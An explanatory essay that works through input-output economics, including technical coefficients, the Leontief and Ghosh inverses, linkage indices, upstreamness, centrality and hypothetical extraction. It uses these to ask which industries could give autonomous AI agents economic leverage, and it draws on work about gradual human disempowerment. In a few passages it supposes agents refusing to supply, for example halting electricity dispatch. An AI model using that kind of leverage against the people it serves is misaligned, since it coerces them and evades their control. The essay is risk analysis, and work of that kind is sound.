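# Where Autonomous AI Agents Could Gain Economic Leverage: What Input-Output Linkages Show

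## The question and the tables behind it

Industries buy from one another. A car maker buys steel, electricity and software, and the steel maker buys electricity and software too. Input-output analysis is the branch of economics that records these purchases in a single table and uses it to calculate how much each industry depends on every other, including through its suppliers' suppliers. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the modern method in the 1930s and won the Nobel prize for it in 1973. Statistical offices now publish input-output tables as part of the national accounts, where they help to measure GDP.

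The same tables are also relevant to a newer question about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work and take actions, such as ordering or paying, without a person approving each step. Suppose agents came to run most of an industry's daily business, including its pricing, its purchasing and the order in which it serves customers. Which industries would give the agents, or whoever directs them, disproportionate influence over the rest of the economy?

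The question comes from a worry that the economy will become dependent on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence in small steps, describes an economy that thrives by the usual measures while AI systems make a growing share of its decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a later stage, when nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. Both papers describe the economy as a whole, but agents will not reach every industry at once, and automating power dispatch presumably matters more than automating hairdressing. A regulator therefore has to choose which industries to examine first.

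No published study seems to have done the whole exercise, but two papers from November 2026 come close in different ways. In *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, Dueñas and Mandel (2026) simulated a world economy of 163 industries in 49 countries and regions and made its digital industries more productive. Those industries became more prominent as suppliers to the others, directly and through intermediaries, and needed fewer purchased inputs per unit of output. This result concerns the industries' position in a network, and the simulation does not model technology adoption or threats to withhold supplies.

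*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a small open economy whose firms buy AI agents from abroad in place of local labour, and examines the effect on national income once wages have fallen as far as workers will accept. With Brazilian accounts as the reference, further use of agents in local services lowers the country's value added if the foreign supplier has more than about 15% of the bargaining power over the savings, however cheap the agents are to run. The threshold is about 66% in exporting industries, which can expand and earn the foreign exchange to pay for agents. The paper focuses on how much income stays at home, and linkages between industries play little part in it. Combining the input-output tables with evidence on AI use and bargaining power therefore means drawing inferences that no single study has tested.

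### Size, importance, control and leverage

It is easy to slide from "this industry is big" to "whoever runs it has power". Several different properties lie along the way.

An industry's size is what it sells or what it adds to GDP. Its structural importance is how much the rest of the economy would lose if its supply stopped. The two can differ greatly. For example, water supply accounts for a tiny part of a city's income, but very little else in the city could operate without it.

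Control is the power to decide what an industry produces, at what price and for whom. Leverage is the ability to change what others do because they would lose access to something they need if they refused. Farming is important everywhere, but no single farmer can force a country to change its behavior by refusing to sell, because thousands of others would go on selling. An electric utility does control supply, but it has little leverage where the law requires it to serve every customer at a price set by a regulator.

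Leverage is easiest to see in relations between states. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, reviews research on how a state with jurisdiction over the central nodes of an economic network can deny its adversaries access to them. A dominant state can also coordinate threats across several economic relationships to extract concessions. In these cases, one party controls something the others need and is willing to use that control as leverage.

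Automation could change who controls an industry without changing the industry's size or structural importance. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that an industry tends towards concentration if the firms that deploy agents have falling marginal costs, and suggests this might happen because agents generate data as they work and the data improve the agents. Control could also become more concentrated without any merger. If a thousand firms let the same developer's agent set their prices, they would be less independent than their number suggests, though this is an inference that input-output tables could not confirm. The tables measure size well and structural importance roughly, but evidence on control and leverage has to come from other sources.

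### Reading a table

*Structure of the World Economy*, Leontief's Nobel lecture (1973), explains the basic idea with coal. A chemical plant that uses coal as a raw material depends on the mines directly. It also depends on them indirectly, in a way its own coal purchases don't show, because its electricity comes from a power station that burns coal.

An input-output table lists what each industry sells to and buys from every other industry in a year, along with its sales to final users and its payments to labour and capital. The table below describes an imaginary three-industry economy, in billions of dollars. The rows list each industry's customers and the columns list its costs.

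| Seller (row) / buyer (column) | Digital services | Manufacturing | Energy | Final demand | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Manufacturing | 10 | 60 | 20 | 110 | 200 |
| Energy | 5 | 30 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| Wages | 50 | 45 | 20 | | |
| Profits and taxes | 25 | 25 | 40 | | |
| Total outlay | 100 | 200 | 100 | | |

The first row shows that Digital services sells 10 to firms in its own industry, 40 to Manufacturing, 10 to Energy and 40 to final demand, meaning households, governments, investors and foreign buyers. The second column shows where Manufacturing's 200 of revenue goes: 40 to digital services, 60 to other manufacturers' goods, 30 to energy, 45 to wages, and 25 to profits and taxes. Wages, profits and taxes together make up value added, which is an industry's output minus its purchased inputs. Value added is 75 in Digital services,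 70 in Manufacturing and 60 in Energy. The total, 205, is this economy's GDP, which must equal total final demand.

Which sector is larger depends on the measure. Manufacturing sells 200, twice as much as Digital services, but it pays 130 of that to suppliers, and Digital services has the higher value added.

These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Leontief's lecture also used a made-up table, and he declined to draw any factual conclusion from it: "The computer received fictitious inputs and necessarily issued fictitious outputs." No factual conclusion should be drawn from this table either.

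Real tables start from surveys, tax records and customs data, which statisticians first arrange by product. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) does this work. Its leaflet *Input-Output Accounts* (2021) describes two tables. A supply table gives the value of each good or service available in the country, whether produced domestically or imported. A use table gives the purchases of each product by industries, individuals, government and foreign buyers. Statisticians then combine the two into a table of industries against industries. This step requires an assumption, because the use table shows that a hospital bought software but not which industry wrote it, and some software comes from firms outside the software industry. Statisticians commonly assume that every buyer of a product draws on the industries producing it in proportion to their market shares.

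### From purchases to total requirements

A technical coefficient is the value of one industry's product that another industry uses per unit of its own output. Manufacturing buys 40 of digital services to produce 200, so the coefficient is 40/200 = 0.20. Leontief called such columns of input requirements the "cooking recipes" of industries. Dividing every purchase by the buyer's output gives the whole matrix of coefficients, which economists write as A:

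| A | Digital services | Manufacturing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Manufacturing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Energy | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Now write x for the list of total outputs (100, 200, 100) and f for the list of final demands (40, 110, 55). Each industry's output goes either to other producers or to final users, so

x = Ax + f.

The term Ax is what industries use up in producing x. Moving it to the left gives (I − A)x = f, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number one. Solving for output gives

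x = (I − A)⁻¹f.

The Leontief inverse, (I − A)⁻¹, gives the total output, direct and indirect, that each industry must produce per unit of final demand.

The inverse can be read as successive rounds of purchases. Suppose final users want another 100 of manufactured goods. To produce that 100, manufacturers need 20 of digital services, 30 of other manufactured goods and 15 of energy. The suppliers of those inputs then buy the inputs they need, and so do their own suppliers.

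| | Digital services | Manufacturing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final order | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| First round of inputs | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Second round | 9.5 | 14 | 7 |
| Third round | 4.5 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| All rounds, without end | 37.9 | 156.3 | 28.2 |

Each round is the one before it multiplied by A, so the total is f + Af + A²f + A³f and so on. The rounds shrink because every industry here spends less than a dollar on inputs for each dollar it produces, and the sum therefore settles down. To see what it settles to, call the sum of the matrices S = I + A + A² + …. Multiplying S by A gives the same series without its first term, so S − AS = I. That is the same as (I − A)S = I, which makes S the Leontief inverse. For the example it is:

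| (I − A)⁻¹ | Digital services | Manufacturing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 1.165 | 0.379 | 0.214 |
| Manufacturing | 0.194 | 1.563 | 0.369 |
| Energy | 0.097 | 0.282 | 1.184 |

The middle column restates the last line of the previous table per unit instead of per hundred. A manufacturer buys 20 cents of digital services for each dollar of output. Delivering a dollar of manufactured goods to a final user takes almost 38 cents of digital services in total, because the other manufacturers and the energy companies in the supply chain also use them.

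Multiplying the first row by final demand shows that more than half of the digital industry's output ends up in other industries' products. Of the 100 of digital output, 46.6 serves final purchases of digital services, 41.7 serves final purchases of manufactured goods, and 11.7 serves final purchases of energy.

### Who publishes the tables, and how late

The most detailed tables are usually the least current. BEA publishes American tables at four levels, from 15 industry groups to 402 industries, but produces the finest level mostly for benchmark years, those ending in 2 or 7. These tables can take years to appear. *Preview of the 2023 Comprehensive Update of the National Economic Accounts* (McCulla, Turner and Mataloni, 2023) gave September 2023 as the release date for the detailed 2017 tables. Coarser tables, with 71 industries, come out every year, but they rest partly on older data.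 For the update of 30 September 2026, BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) listed business tax tabulations for 2023 and stated that even preliminary ones for 2024 would not be ready.

The OECD links national tables into one for the whole world. *Development of OECD Inter-Country Input-Output Database and related indicators, 2025 edition* (Yamano, Webb and colleagues, 2026) describes tables that cover 80 economies and 50 industries from 1995 to 2022. Its inventory of sources lists no 2022 national table for the United States, China or Germany, so the 2022 entries for those countries rest on other evidence. The FIGARO tables from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, are slightly more detailed and more recent, with 64 industries and data up to 2023 (*FIGARO tables and applications*). Eurostat has also begun to publish tables with 88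 industries, but countries supply these voluntarily, and only eight had done so when EU Reporter published *Detailed supply, use, and input-output tables out now*.

Researchers who need finer detail often use EXIOBASE, the academic database from which Dueñas and Mandel take their 163 industries. Its economic data also stop at 2022. The EXIOBASE consortium's *EXIOBASE 3* (2026) extends the series to later years with trade and macroeconomic figures, but advises caution in using those years because more of their content is interpolated. *FIGARO-E3*, by Cazcarro, Usubiaga-Liaño and colleagues, splits the official European tables into 175 industries but covers only 2015.

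OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so the world tables describe an economy with almost no AI agents. They can show which industries others relied on just before agents arrived. Applying them to the present assumes that this pattern has not changed much since.

The tables also have no row for AI. Arora (2026), the director of BEA, explains that official statistics have no separate AI industry because several sectors share the production of AI. The OECD's classification combines computer programming and information services into a single industry, which puts a large cloud computing company in the same row as a two-person web design firm. Such broad rows can also hide linkages. *Appendix D*, a textbook's guide to the method, warns that two industries that seem weakly linked in a 15-sector table may be tightly connected in a 400-sector table.

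### What the model assumes and what money leaves out

Going from a table to the Leontief inverse requires assumptions that the table itself does not. One is that industries use inputs in fixed proportions, so another 100 of manufactured goods always takes another 20 of digital services in the first round, whatever digital services cost. *Appendix D* defends this assumption for short periods, since nobody can quickly redesign a car to use less steel, but concedes that buyers can substitute a good deal over decades. Another assumption is that each industry makes one product, so a dollar spent anywhere in its row buys the same thing.

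The assumption least suited to a question about withheld supply is that industries face no capacity limits. In the example, the digital industry delivers its extra 37.9 without running short of staff, chips or electricity. Output always follows demand, so a shortage cannot occur in the model. *Appendix D* fairly calls it "an accounting framework, not a behavioral model". The inverse gives the production that a set of purchases requires, but it does not show how buyers would behave if a supplier refused them.

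Other gaps come from measuring everything in money, and they matter more for AI than for steel. One is that cheap inputs look unimportant. Suppose the price of digital services halves and manufacturers respond by using 50% more of them. Their spending falls from 40 to 30 and, if their own sales are unchanged, the coefficient drops from 0.20 to 0.15, even though they rely on digital services more than before. The OECD acknowledges that tables in current prices mix real changes with price changes, and has started to publish tables in the previous year's prices to separate the two. That does not help with services that are free to the user. Open-source software has no sales to record, and a search engine funded by advertising appears as a supplier to advertisers rather than to the people and firms that use it.

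The recipes also leave out investment. Yamano and colleagues count business investment as final demand, so a manufacturer's purchase of servers does not enter the coefficients that link manufacturing to electronics. National accountants treat long-lived software the same way. An industry could therefore depend heavily on machines and programs it bought three years ago, while its current purchases reveal little of that dependence.

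The tables also record agents differently depending on how a firm obtains them. If manufacturers spend 10 on agents from the digital industry instead of on wages, wages fall from 45 to 35, purchases of digital services rise from 40 to 50, and the digital coefficient rises from 0.20 to 0.25. If the supplier is foreign, as in Levy Yeyati's model, the 10 becomes an import. If the manufacturers' own engineers built the agents and running them costs almost nothing, wages fall, profits rise, and purchases between industries stay the same. The agents do the same work in all three cases, so a rising digital coefficient is a poor measure of how much of an industry agents run.

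Data flows barely appear in the tables either. A company that hosts other firms' records or carries their payments learns a lot about them, but the table records only its fee. *Artificial Intelligence* treats such knowledge as a source of power separate from the power to cut someone off.

The table also doesn't show who has the right to set a price, turn a customer away or switch a system off. Statisticians sort workplaces by what they produce, so one company can own workplaces in several rows, and a single row can contain thousands of rivals. The 40 that Manufacturing pays to Digital services would be the same whether a purchasing manager signed every order or an agent at one firm placed them all with an agent at another.

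## Measuring how strongly an industry is tied to the others

The Leontief inverse has nine entries for the three-industry example but more than 26,000 for a table of 163 industries, too many to rank industries by reading them. Linkage indices condense each industry's row or column into a single number. Economists developed them in the 1950s, and Albert Hirschman used the idea to ask where a poor country should invest first. A new steel mill brings orders to coal mines and supplies steel to local car makers, and industries differ in how much they stimulate their suppliers and customers. The indices therefore measure how far a stimulus spreads. They were not designed to identify influence and are an imperfect fit for that purpose.

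### Backward and forward linkages

An industry's backward linkage is how much its production draws on its suppliers, directly and indirectly. The usual index is the sum of the industry's column in the Leontief inverse. If l_ij is the entry in row i and column j, the backward linkage of industry j is

b_j = l_1j + l_2j + … + l_nj.

For Manufacturing, the sum is 0.379 + 1.563 + 0.282 = 2.22. Delivering a dollar of manufactured goods to a final user takes $2.22 of output across the economy, including that dollar of goods. The Danish economist Poul Nørregaard Rasmussen divided each industry's sum by the average for all industries, so a value above 1 means a stronger linkage than average.

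A forward linkage is how much other industries draw on an industry's product, directly and indirectly. To calculate it, economists divide each sale by the seller's output instead of the buyer's. Digital services sells 40 of its 100 to Manufacturing, so the share is 0.40. These shares form a matrix B, and G = (I − B)⁻¹ is the Ghosh inverse, after the economist Ambica Ghosh. The forward linkage of industry i is the sum of its row:

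f_i = g_i1 + g_i2 + … + g_in.

| | Digital services | Manufacturing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward linkage | 1.46 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Divided by the average | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| Forward linkage | 2.14 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Divided by the average | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Digital services ranks last by backward linkage and first by forward linkage. It spends only 25 of its 100 on inputs, so it brings little business to suppliers, but it sells 60 of its 100 to producers.

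Analysts often sort industries into four groups using the two normalised indices. An industry above 1 on both is a key industry, and one below 1 on both is weakly linked. One above 1 only on the backward index is backward-oriented, like Manufacturing here, and one above 1 only on the forward index is forward-oriented, like Digital services. The example has no key industry. Energy is classed as weakly linked, even though factories would stop without power, because the indices measure only the dollar value of transactions. The groups are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an industry's output were cut off.

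The forward index seems more relevant to leverage, because sellers can threaten to withhold supplies from buyers. A strong backward linkage could also matter, because whoever does the purchasing for Manufacturing decides which suppliers get orders, and an agent could handle purchasing as well as pricing.

Rasmussen measured forward linkages differently, by adding up the rows of the Leontief inverse. In the example, this puts Manufacturing first with 2.13, ahead of Digital services with 1.76 and Energy with 1.56. Temurshoev and Oosterhaven (2010), in *On Input-Output Linkage Measures*, consider this measure inferior. It shows how much each industry would have to produce if final demand rose by one unit for every industry at once, but in real economies demand does not rise by the same dollar amount for haircuts as for cars.

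Neither index accounts for dependence in both directions, but the net linkages that Temurshoev and Oosterhaven discuss do. The net backward linkage divides the output that final purchases from an industry support throughout the economy by the industry's own output. Final purchases of digital services support output of 58 (40 × 1.46), and the digital industry produces 100, so its ratio is 0.58. A ratio below 1 means that the industry depends on the others more than they depend on it. The ratio for Manufacturing is 1.22. The net forward linkage, which Temurshoev and Oosterhaven propose as a counterpart, starts from value added instead of final demand. It is 1.60 for Digital services and 0.65 for Manufacturing. The direction of dependence therefore reverses when dependence means needing inputs rather than needing customers.

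The same method works for anything an industry uses or generates in proportion to its output, such as jobs, water or emissions. For example, a dollar of final demand for digital services supports 65 cents of wages across the economy, compared with 60 cents for manufactured goods and 43 cents for energy. Suppose agents take over work that accounts for half the wages in digital services, and the savings go to profits. The 65 cents would fall to 35, but every linkage based on output would stay the same, because purchases between industries would not have changed.

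### What the Ghosh inverse means

Economists have argued since the 1980s about how to interpret the inverse behind the forward index. Ghosh's model reverses the direction of Leontief's. Production starts from labour and capital, each industry distributes its output among buyers in fixed shares, and the buyers turn whatever they receive into more output. In symbols,

x′ = v′(I − B)⁻¹,

where v lists each industry's value added and the prime marks a list written as a row.

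Suppose the digital industry adds 10 billion dollars' worth of programmers' work. The Ghosh inverse entry linking it to Manufacturing is 0.757, so in the model Manufacturing's output rises by 7.6 billion, even though no factory has hired a worker or installed a machine. The economist Jan Oosterhaven has objected to this since 1988. The model treats all of an industry's inputs as perfect substitutes, and in *On Math versus Econ in Input-Output Models*, Oosterhaven (2025) calls the result unacceptable because it allows new cars without engines.

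The assumption is just as much of a problem when supply falls. Suppose manufacturers with total costs of 200 lose half their digital services, a loss worth 20. In Ghosh's model, their output falls by 10% in the first round, because a dollar of any input can replace a dollar of any other. With Leontief's fixed recipe, it would fall by half. Some researchers have suggested that Ghosh's model is more plausible for disasters than for expansions, but Oosterhaven, in *Price re-interpretations of the basic IO quantity models*, sees no foundation for the distinction. The example supports that view, since a factory needs electricity just as much when the supply is shrinking as when it is growing.

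Dietzenbacher (1997), in *In Vindication of the Ghosh Model*, offered a way out by reading the model as one about prices. Quantities stay fixed, and what spreads from industry to industry is a change in costs. The equivalence takes two lines to prove. In Leontief's price model, the price of a product equals the cost of its inputs plus value added per unit: p′ = p′A + c′. Multiply each industry's equation by its output and, because purchases are the same whether one divides them by the buyer's output or the seller's, the result is

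p′x̂ = p′x̂B + v′,

where x̂ is the matrix with outputs on its diagonal, so that p′x̂ lists the value of each industry's output. This is Ghosh's equation with values in place of quantities.

On this reading, if the digital industry raises its profits by 10 billion through higher prices and every buyer passes the cost on, digital prices rise by 11.7%, the price of manufactured goods by 3.8% and the price of energy by 2.1%. Final users pay the whole 10 billion, with 4.7 billion coming from their purchases of digital services and 5.3 billion from their other purchases.

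Oosterhaven accepts Ghosh's model as a price model but still rejects it as a quantity model. *About the reinterpretation of the Ghosh model as a price model* objects that Dietzenbacher has to assume that prices and quantities move separately, while Ghosh's model does not determine prices at all. Guerra and Sancho tried to repair the quantity model by adding a rule that makes value added respond to supply shocks, which they say solves the problem "to some extent". Manresa and Sancho (2020), in *A follow-up note on the plausibility of the Leontief and Ghosh closed models*, found that a version of Leontief's model which feeds part of final demand back into production has anomalies that mirror those in Ghosh's. This weakens the case for trusting Leontief's model without question, but it does little to support Ghosh's.

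The forward index therefore shows how widely a price increase would spread if buyers passed it on in full and kept buying the same amounts. Those assumptions are a reasonable first approximation for an agent that sets prices. The index cannot show how much output other industries would lose if the agent stopped selling.

### Distance from the final buyer

*Measuring the Upstreamness of Production and Trade Flows* (Antràs, Chor and colleagues, 2012) defines an industry's upstreamness as the average number of steps its output takes to reach final users. Output sold directly to final users counts as one step, output that passes through one other stage of production counts as two, and so on. In the example, 40% of digital output takes one step, 31.5% takes two, 15% takes three, and the rest takes more. The average is 2.14, the same as the forward linkage. The two measures always agree in an economy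 without foreign trade or inventories.

Upstreamness adds an interpretation that does not depend on the Ghosh dispute, because it describes where output went in a given year without assuming how producers respond to shortages. By convention, it counts every production step equally, whether the step turns ore into metal or puts a label on a bottle.

Antràs and colleagues calculated the measure for 426 American industries from the 2002 tables. The mean was 2.09. Nineteen industries had the minimum of 1 because all their output went to final use, and petrochemicals had the maximum of 4.65. Cars, furniture and footwear were the manufacturing industries closest to final users, while copper smelting, at 4.36, was among the furthest. The ranking is fairly similar from country to country. The correlation was 0.85 between the United States and the European Union, but only 0.56 between the Czech Republic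 and Luxembourg.

Later work casts some doubt on the precision of such figures. *Beyond Commodities and Industries*, by Aroca, Dietzenbacher and colleagues, argues that the usual implementation is incorrect because of how it handles supply and use tables, which list products against industries. *Upstreamness and downstreamness in input-output analysis from local and aggregate information*, by Bartolucci, Caccioli and colleagues (2025), shows that an industry's position can be estimated well from much less than the full table. The example suggests why, since the share of output each industry sells to producers (60% for digital services and 45% for each of the other two) already puts the industries in the right order, including the tie. A high forward linkage may mean little more than that an industry sells mostly to businesses.

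### Centrality

Linkages and upstreamness describe an industry per dollar of its output, so a tiny specialised chemicals industry can score higher than the whole electricity industry. Network centrality takes an industry's size into account, and also measures how evenly an economy spreads its dependence across industries.

*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows how shocks to individual industries can fail to cancel out across the economy when industries buy from one another. Economists long had a good reason to ignore such shocks. If 100 equal, unconnected industries each fluctuate independently by 10%, most of the ups and downs cancel and GDP fluctuates by only about 1%. In the paper's model, each industry has a weight, which is the effect of its productivity on GDP after the change has passed through to its customers, their customers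 and so on. If one industry has a weight of 0.3 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.7, the same independent shocks move GDP by about 3%.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that shocks to single industries cause sizable fluctuations in the whole economy only if industries play very unequal roles as suppliers. An economy may therefore be fragile if all its industries rely on the same few suppliers, even if those suppliers are several steps away in the supply chain. The number of empty cells in the input-output table does not affect this, so an economy is not fragile just because every industry trades with every other.

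The averaging argument also requires the shocks to be independent, and AI agents could make them correlated even if purchases between industries stayed the same. If the same developer's agent ran all 100 industries and one fault lowered productivity in each by 10%, GDP would fall by about 10%. Centrality measures based on purchases would not show this risk, because the industries would all depend on the same software rather than on one industry's product.

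In standard models of this kind, an industry's weight is its Domar weight, or its sales divided by GDP. In the example, this is 0.98 for Manufacturing and 0.49 for each of the others. Sales capture indirect ties as well as direct ones. Total output is (I − A)⁻¹f, so an industry's sales include whatever its customers' customers need from it.

Bahal and Lenzo (2023) argue that the Domar weight understates systemic importance. A disrupted producer often changes both what it buys and what it sells, so the disturbance reaches its suppliers and customers at the same time. Their measure, scale centrality, combines the two effects. The highest-scoring industries are typically downstream, close to the final user. Anyone who relies on the forward index and looks for influence only among upstream suppliers would miss these industries.

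### Rankings differ by country and change over time

*Which Sectors of a Modern Economy are most Central?* (2010) used two measures of centrality to compare many countries' input-output tables, each with 47 sectors. One measure is based on a random walk through the network of purchases, and the other counts how often such walks pass through a sector. Finance and insurance was the most central sector in Luxembourg. In Germany it was either wholesale and retail trade or motor vehicles, depending on the measure. A list of critical industries for one country may therefore not suit its neighbour, and two defensible measures can produce different lists for the same country.

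These rankings also go out of date, and the change isn't always visible in sales figures. Bahal and Lenzo found that an industry's scale centrality can change substantially over time while its Domar weight stays stable. The American upstreamness figures come from 2002, four years before Amazon began renting out computing capacity, so they are a poor guide to the current position of software and data processing.

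A broad category in an input-output table, such as a single row for energy, can hide opposite changes within it. In the climate policy simulations for 2026 to 2035 in Dueñas and Mandel (2026), *Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition*, fossil energy became less important as a supplier and more dependent on its own suppliers, while low-carbon energy became more important as a supplier.

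### What digital technology does to the linkages

Dueñas and Mandel's companion simulation of the digital transformation is the closest thing to a forecast of how automation could change the input-output table. They start from the world economy of 2022, assume that productivity in six digital industries rises by 35% over ten years, and then let the economy adjust for five more. The six industries are a mixed group: computer services, post and telecommunications, computers, electrical machinery, communication equipment, and precision instruments, which include watches.

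The two scenarios differ in how easily firms can use digital products in place of people and machines. In the low-embeddedness scenario, digital products are ordinary inputs, and the elasticity of substitution between them and labour or capital is 0.33. In the high-embeddedness scenario, 49 industries modelled as exposed to digital technology combine digital products directly with labour and capital, with an elasticity of 0.80. These industries include banks, hospitals, power stations and retailers.

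| Change by the end of the simulation | Low embeddedness | High embeddedness |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, European Union | about +4% | about +5% |
| GDP, European Union | about +3% | about +3%, slightly higher |
| Output of digital industries, China and Korea | substantial growth | roughly doubles |
| Importance of digital industries as suppliers | rises | generally rises more |
| Inputs that digital industries need per unit of output | fall | fall less |

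Digital industries become more forward-oriented in the four-way classification. They also move upstream, and China's digital industries gain the most as suppliers. Services and manufacturing mostly move the other way, relying more on their suppliers and becoming less important as suppliers themselves.

The simulated rise is limited evidence of influence. Its direction is partly built in, since firms in the model buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. The simulation also measures inputs at constant 2022 prices, which keeps cheap inputs from looking unimportant, but official tables at current prices would show a smaller rise, or none. The supplier measure is Katz centrality, which adds up the rows of a Leontief inverse after shrinking each further step in the chain. Like Rasmussen's forward measure, it gives a small customer industry the same weight as a large one. Dueñas and Mandel warn that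 higher forward centrality need not mean proportionally higher sales. They test a range of productivity gains and elasticities, but report the results for output, prices, GDP and household welfare, not for the linkages.

*How Artificial Intelligence Innovation Reshapes China's Production Network and Trade Structure* (Yang and Wang, 2026) presents a table of innovation flows between Chinese industries. For each class of patent, Yang and Wang combined the probability that one industry produces such inventions with the probability that another uses them, then multiplied the result by the number of Chinese patents. They counted 27 classes as AI and the other 569 as non-AI. They compared these flows with input-output data on purchases between 35 industries from 2007 to 2021.

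Where more AI innovation flowed from one industry to another, the second industry bought more from the first in total, mostly from domestic producers. It also needed slightly less of those inputs per unit of output. Purchases from developed countries rose, while those from developing countries fell. Most of the effect came from mining, manufacturing, utilities and construction. The results held when American AI patents were used to isolate the part of Chinese innovation that Chinese trade could not have caused.

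The fall in input needs is modest. An increase from zero to nearly 20,000 AI patents, about the level within China's electrical equipment industry in 2021, corresponds to a drop of 0.004 in the technical coefficient, or 0.4 cents per dollar of output. That is small compared with a main supplier's share, though many pairs of industries trade little more than that. Several of the main estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and the matching of patents to industries is rough. It attributes 40% of inventions in the patent class for digital data processing to real estate, presumably because software firms share a category with property companies.

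Patents are also a weak proxy for the use of agents, and the main sample ends before ChatGPT. Still, the study raises doubt about the simulation, in which most non-digital industries need more inputs per unit of output. Yang and Wang find that industries need fewer inputs, including indirect ones, where AI innovation is strong. One explanation is that the simulation makes only the digital suppliers more productive, whereas AI can also help a factory waste less steel. If agents both raise digital suppliers' productivity and reduce waste elsewhere, digital industries could become more important as suppliers while other industries need less from one another.

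## Hypothetical extraction of an industry from the table

A more direct way to measure an industry's importance is to remove it from the table and calculate how much the economy shrinks. Economists call this hypothetical extraction. It gives a loss in dollars, which is easier to interpret than a linkage index. But the figure is easy to misread, because the calculation assumes that the remaining industries still get everything they used to buy from the removed one.

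### Deleting the digital industry

The procedure has four steps:

1. Delete the industry's row and column from the coefficient matrix A, along with its final demand.
2. Keep the coefficients and final demand of every other industry.
3. Solve x = (I − A)⁻¹f for the smaller table.
4. Compare the new outputs with the old ones.

In the three-industry example, deleting Digital services leaves two equations, where M is the output of Manufacturing and E the output of Energy:

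M = 0.30M + 0.20E + 110

E = 0.15M + 0.10E + 55

The solution is M = 183.3 and E = 91.7. The two industries used to produce 200 and 100, so together they lose 25, or about 8% of their output. Extracting each industry in turn gives:

| Industry extracted | Loss in Digital services | Loss in Manufacturing | Loss in Energy | Total loss to the others | Share of the others' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
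| Digital services | | 16.7 | 8.3 | 25 | 8% |
| Manufacturing | 48.4 | | 36.0 | 84 | 42% |
| Energy | 18.0 | 31.1 | | 49 | 16% |

There is a shortcut for large tables. Temurshoev (2009), in *A Generalized Hypothetical Extraction Analysis*, proved that the economy's total loss from extracting industry j is

b_j x_j / l_jj,

where b_j is the industry's backward linkage, x_j its output and l_jj its own diagonal entry in the Leontief inverse. For Digital services, this is 1.456 × 100 / 1.165 = 125, which consists of the industry's own 100 and the 25 that the others lose.

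Analysts can include or exclude the extracted industry's own output, and this choice can change the ranking. Dietzenbacher and Lahr, in *Expanding Extractions*, prefer to measure the loss in value added, since that is what GDP counts. If the extracted industry's own value added is included, removing Digital services lowers the example economy's GDP of 205 by 86, and removing Energy lowers it by 84. Digital services then ranks slightly higher, even though the loss to other industries is about twice as large when Energy is removed.

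Researchers often trace the method to a 1968 article by Günter Strassert, who deleted whole industries in this way. Dietzenbacher and Lahr credit two earlier works, by Paelinck, de Caevel and Degueldre (1965) and by Ronald Miller (1966).

### The loss is a loss of customers

Before the extraction, Digital services bought 10 of manufactured goods and 5 of energy. To deliver those 15, Manufacturing and Energy had to produce 25 in total, because each also needs inputs from its own industry and from the other. Extracting Digital services removes these orders, so the combined output of Manufacturing and Energy falls by 25.

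Losing the digital industry as a supplier, however, does not reduce the other industries' output in this calculation. Manufacturers still use 20 cents of digital services per dollar of output, and energy companies still use 10 cents. At their new levels of output they need 46 of digital services between them, but no industry in the table produces any. The two equations have a solution only because they don't include the constraint that these services must be supplied.

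The result depends little on the industry's role as a supplier, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose manufacturers spent 60 on digital services instead of 40, households spent 20 instead of 40, and manufacturers' profits fell to cover the extra spending. Manufacturing would rely much more heavily on digital services, but the other two industries would still lose 25 if the digital industry were extracted.

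Researchers usually assume that the missing inputs come from abroad. Dietzenbacher and Lahr write that imports "presumably" replace them. *Hypothetical extractions from a global perspective* (Dietzenbacher, van Burken and Kondo, 2019) points out that researchers often leave this assumption unstated. The assumption fails in a table for the whole world, because there is nowhere outside it to import from. In an earlier abstract, Dietzenbacher and van Burken describe the result as "importing from Mars" and propose a modified method for global tables.

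Economists often describe extraction as a shutdown, which makes it easy to forget the assumption that imports replace the extracted industry's output. *Hypothetical Extraction, Contraction, and Expansion Models*, a set of Asian Development Bank training slides by Mores and Sanchez, introduces extraction as a way to simulate all of an economy's hotels being wiped out, although it also states the import assumption. In the slides' example, extracting Pakistan's textile industry from the 2020 table removes $27 billion of textile output and $24 billion of output elsewhere, including $15 billion in agriculture. Farmers lose the most outside the textile industry because the mills stop buying from them, while Pakistani tailors presumably keep sewing with imported cloth.

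Hypothetical extraction therefore measures how much trade between domestic industries would disappear if an industry closed and foreign suppliers replaced it. Temurshoev suggests that governments could use the method when deciding whether to rescue a failing industry, and cites the Dutch aircraft maker Fokker and the Belgian airline Sabena as companies whose collapse ended a national industry. Belgians could still fly with other airlines after Sabena closed in 2001, so the assumption that foreign suppliers step in fits that case fairly well.

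Hypothetical extraction fits a sudden refusal to supply much less well, because it assumes that imports replace the missing input. If an agent that dispatched a country's electricity stopped doing so, factories could not import enough power within hours, and the threat would come from that shortage.

Some newer variants treat the switch to other suppliers more realistically. *An extension of the hypothetical extraction method* (Guerra and Sancho, 2024) adds the price changes that follow when buyers switch between domestic and imported products. *EXTRACTION-CUM-SUBSTITUTION* (Escaith) combines extraction with substitution to study trade conflicts between two countries. Calculating what happens when no other supplier exists still requires a different kind of model.

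### Separating purchases from sales

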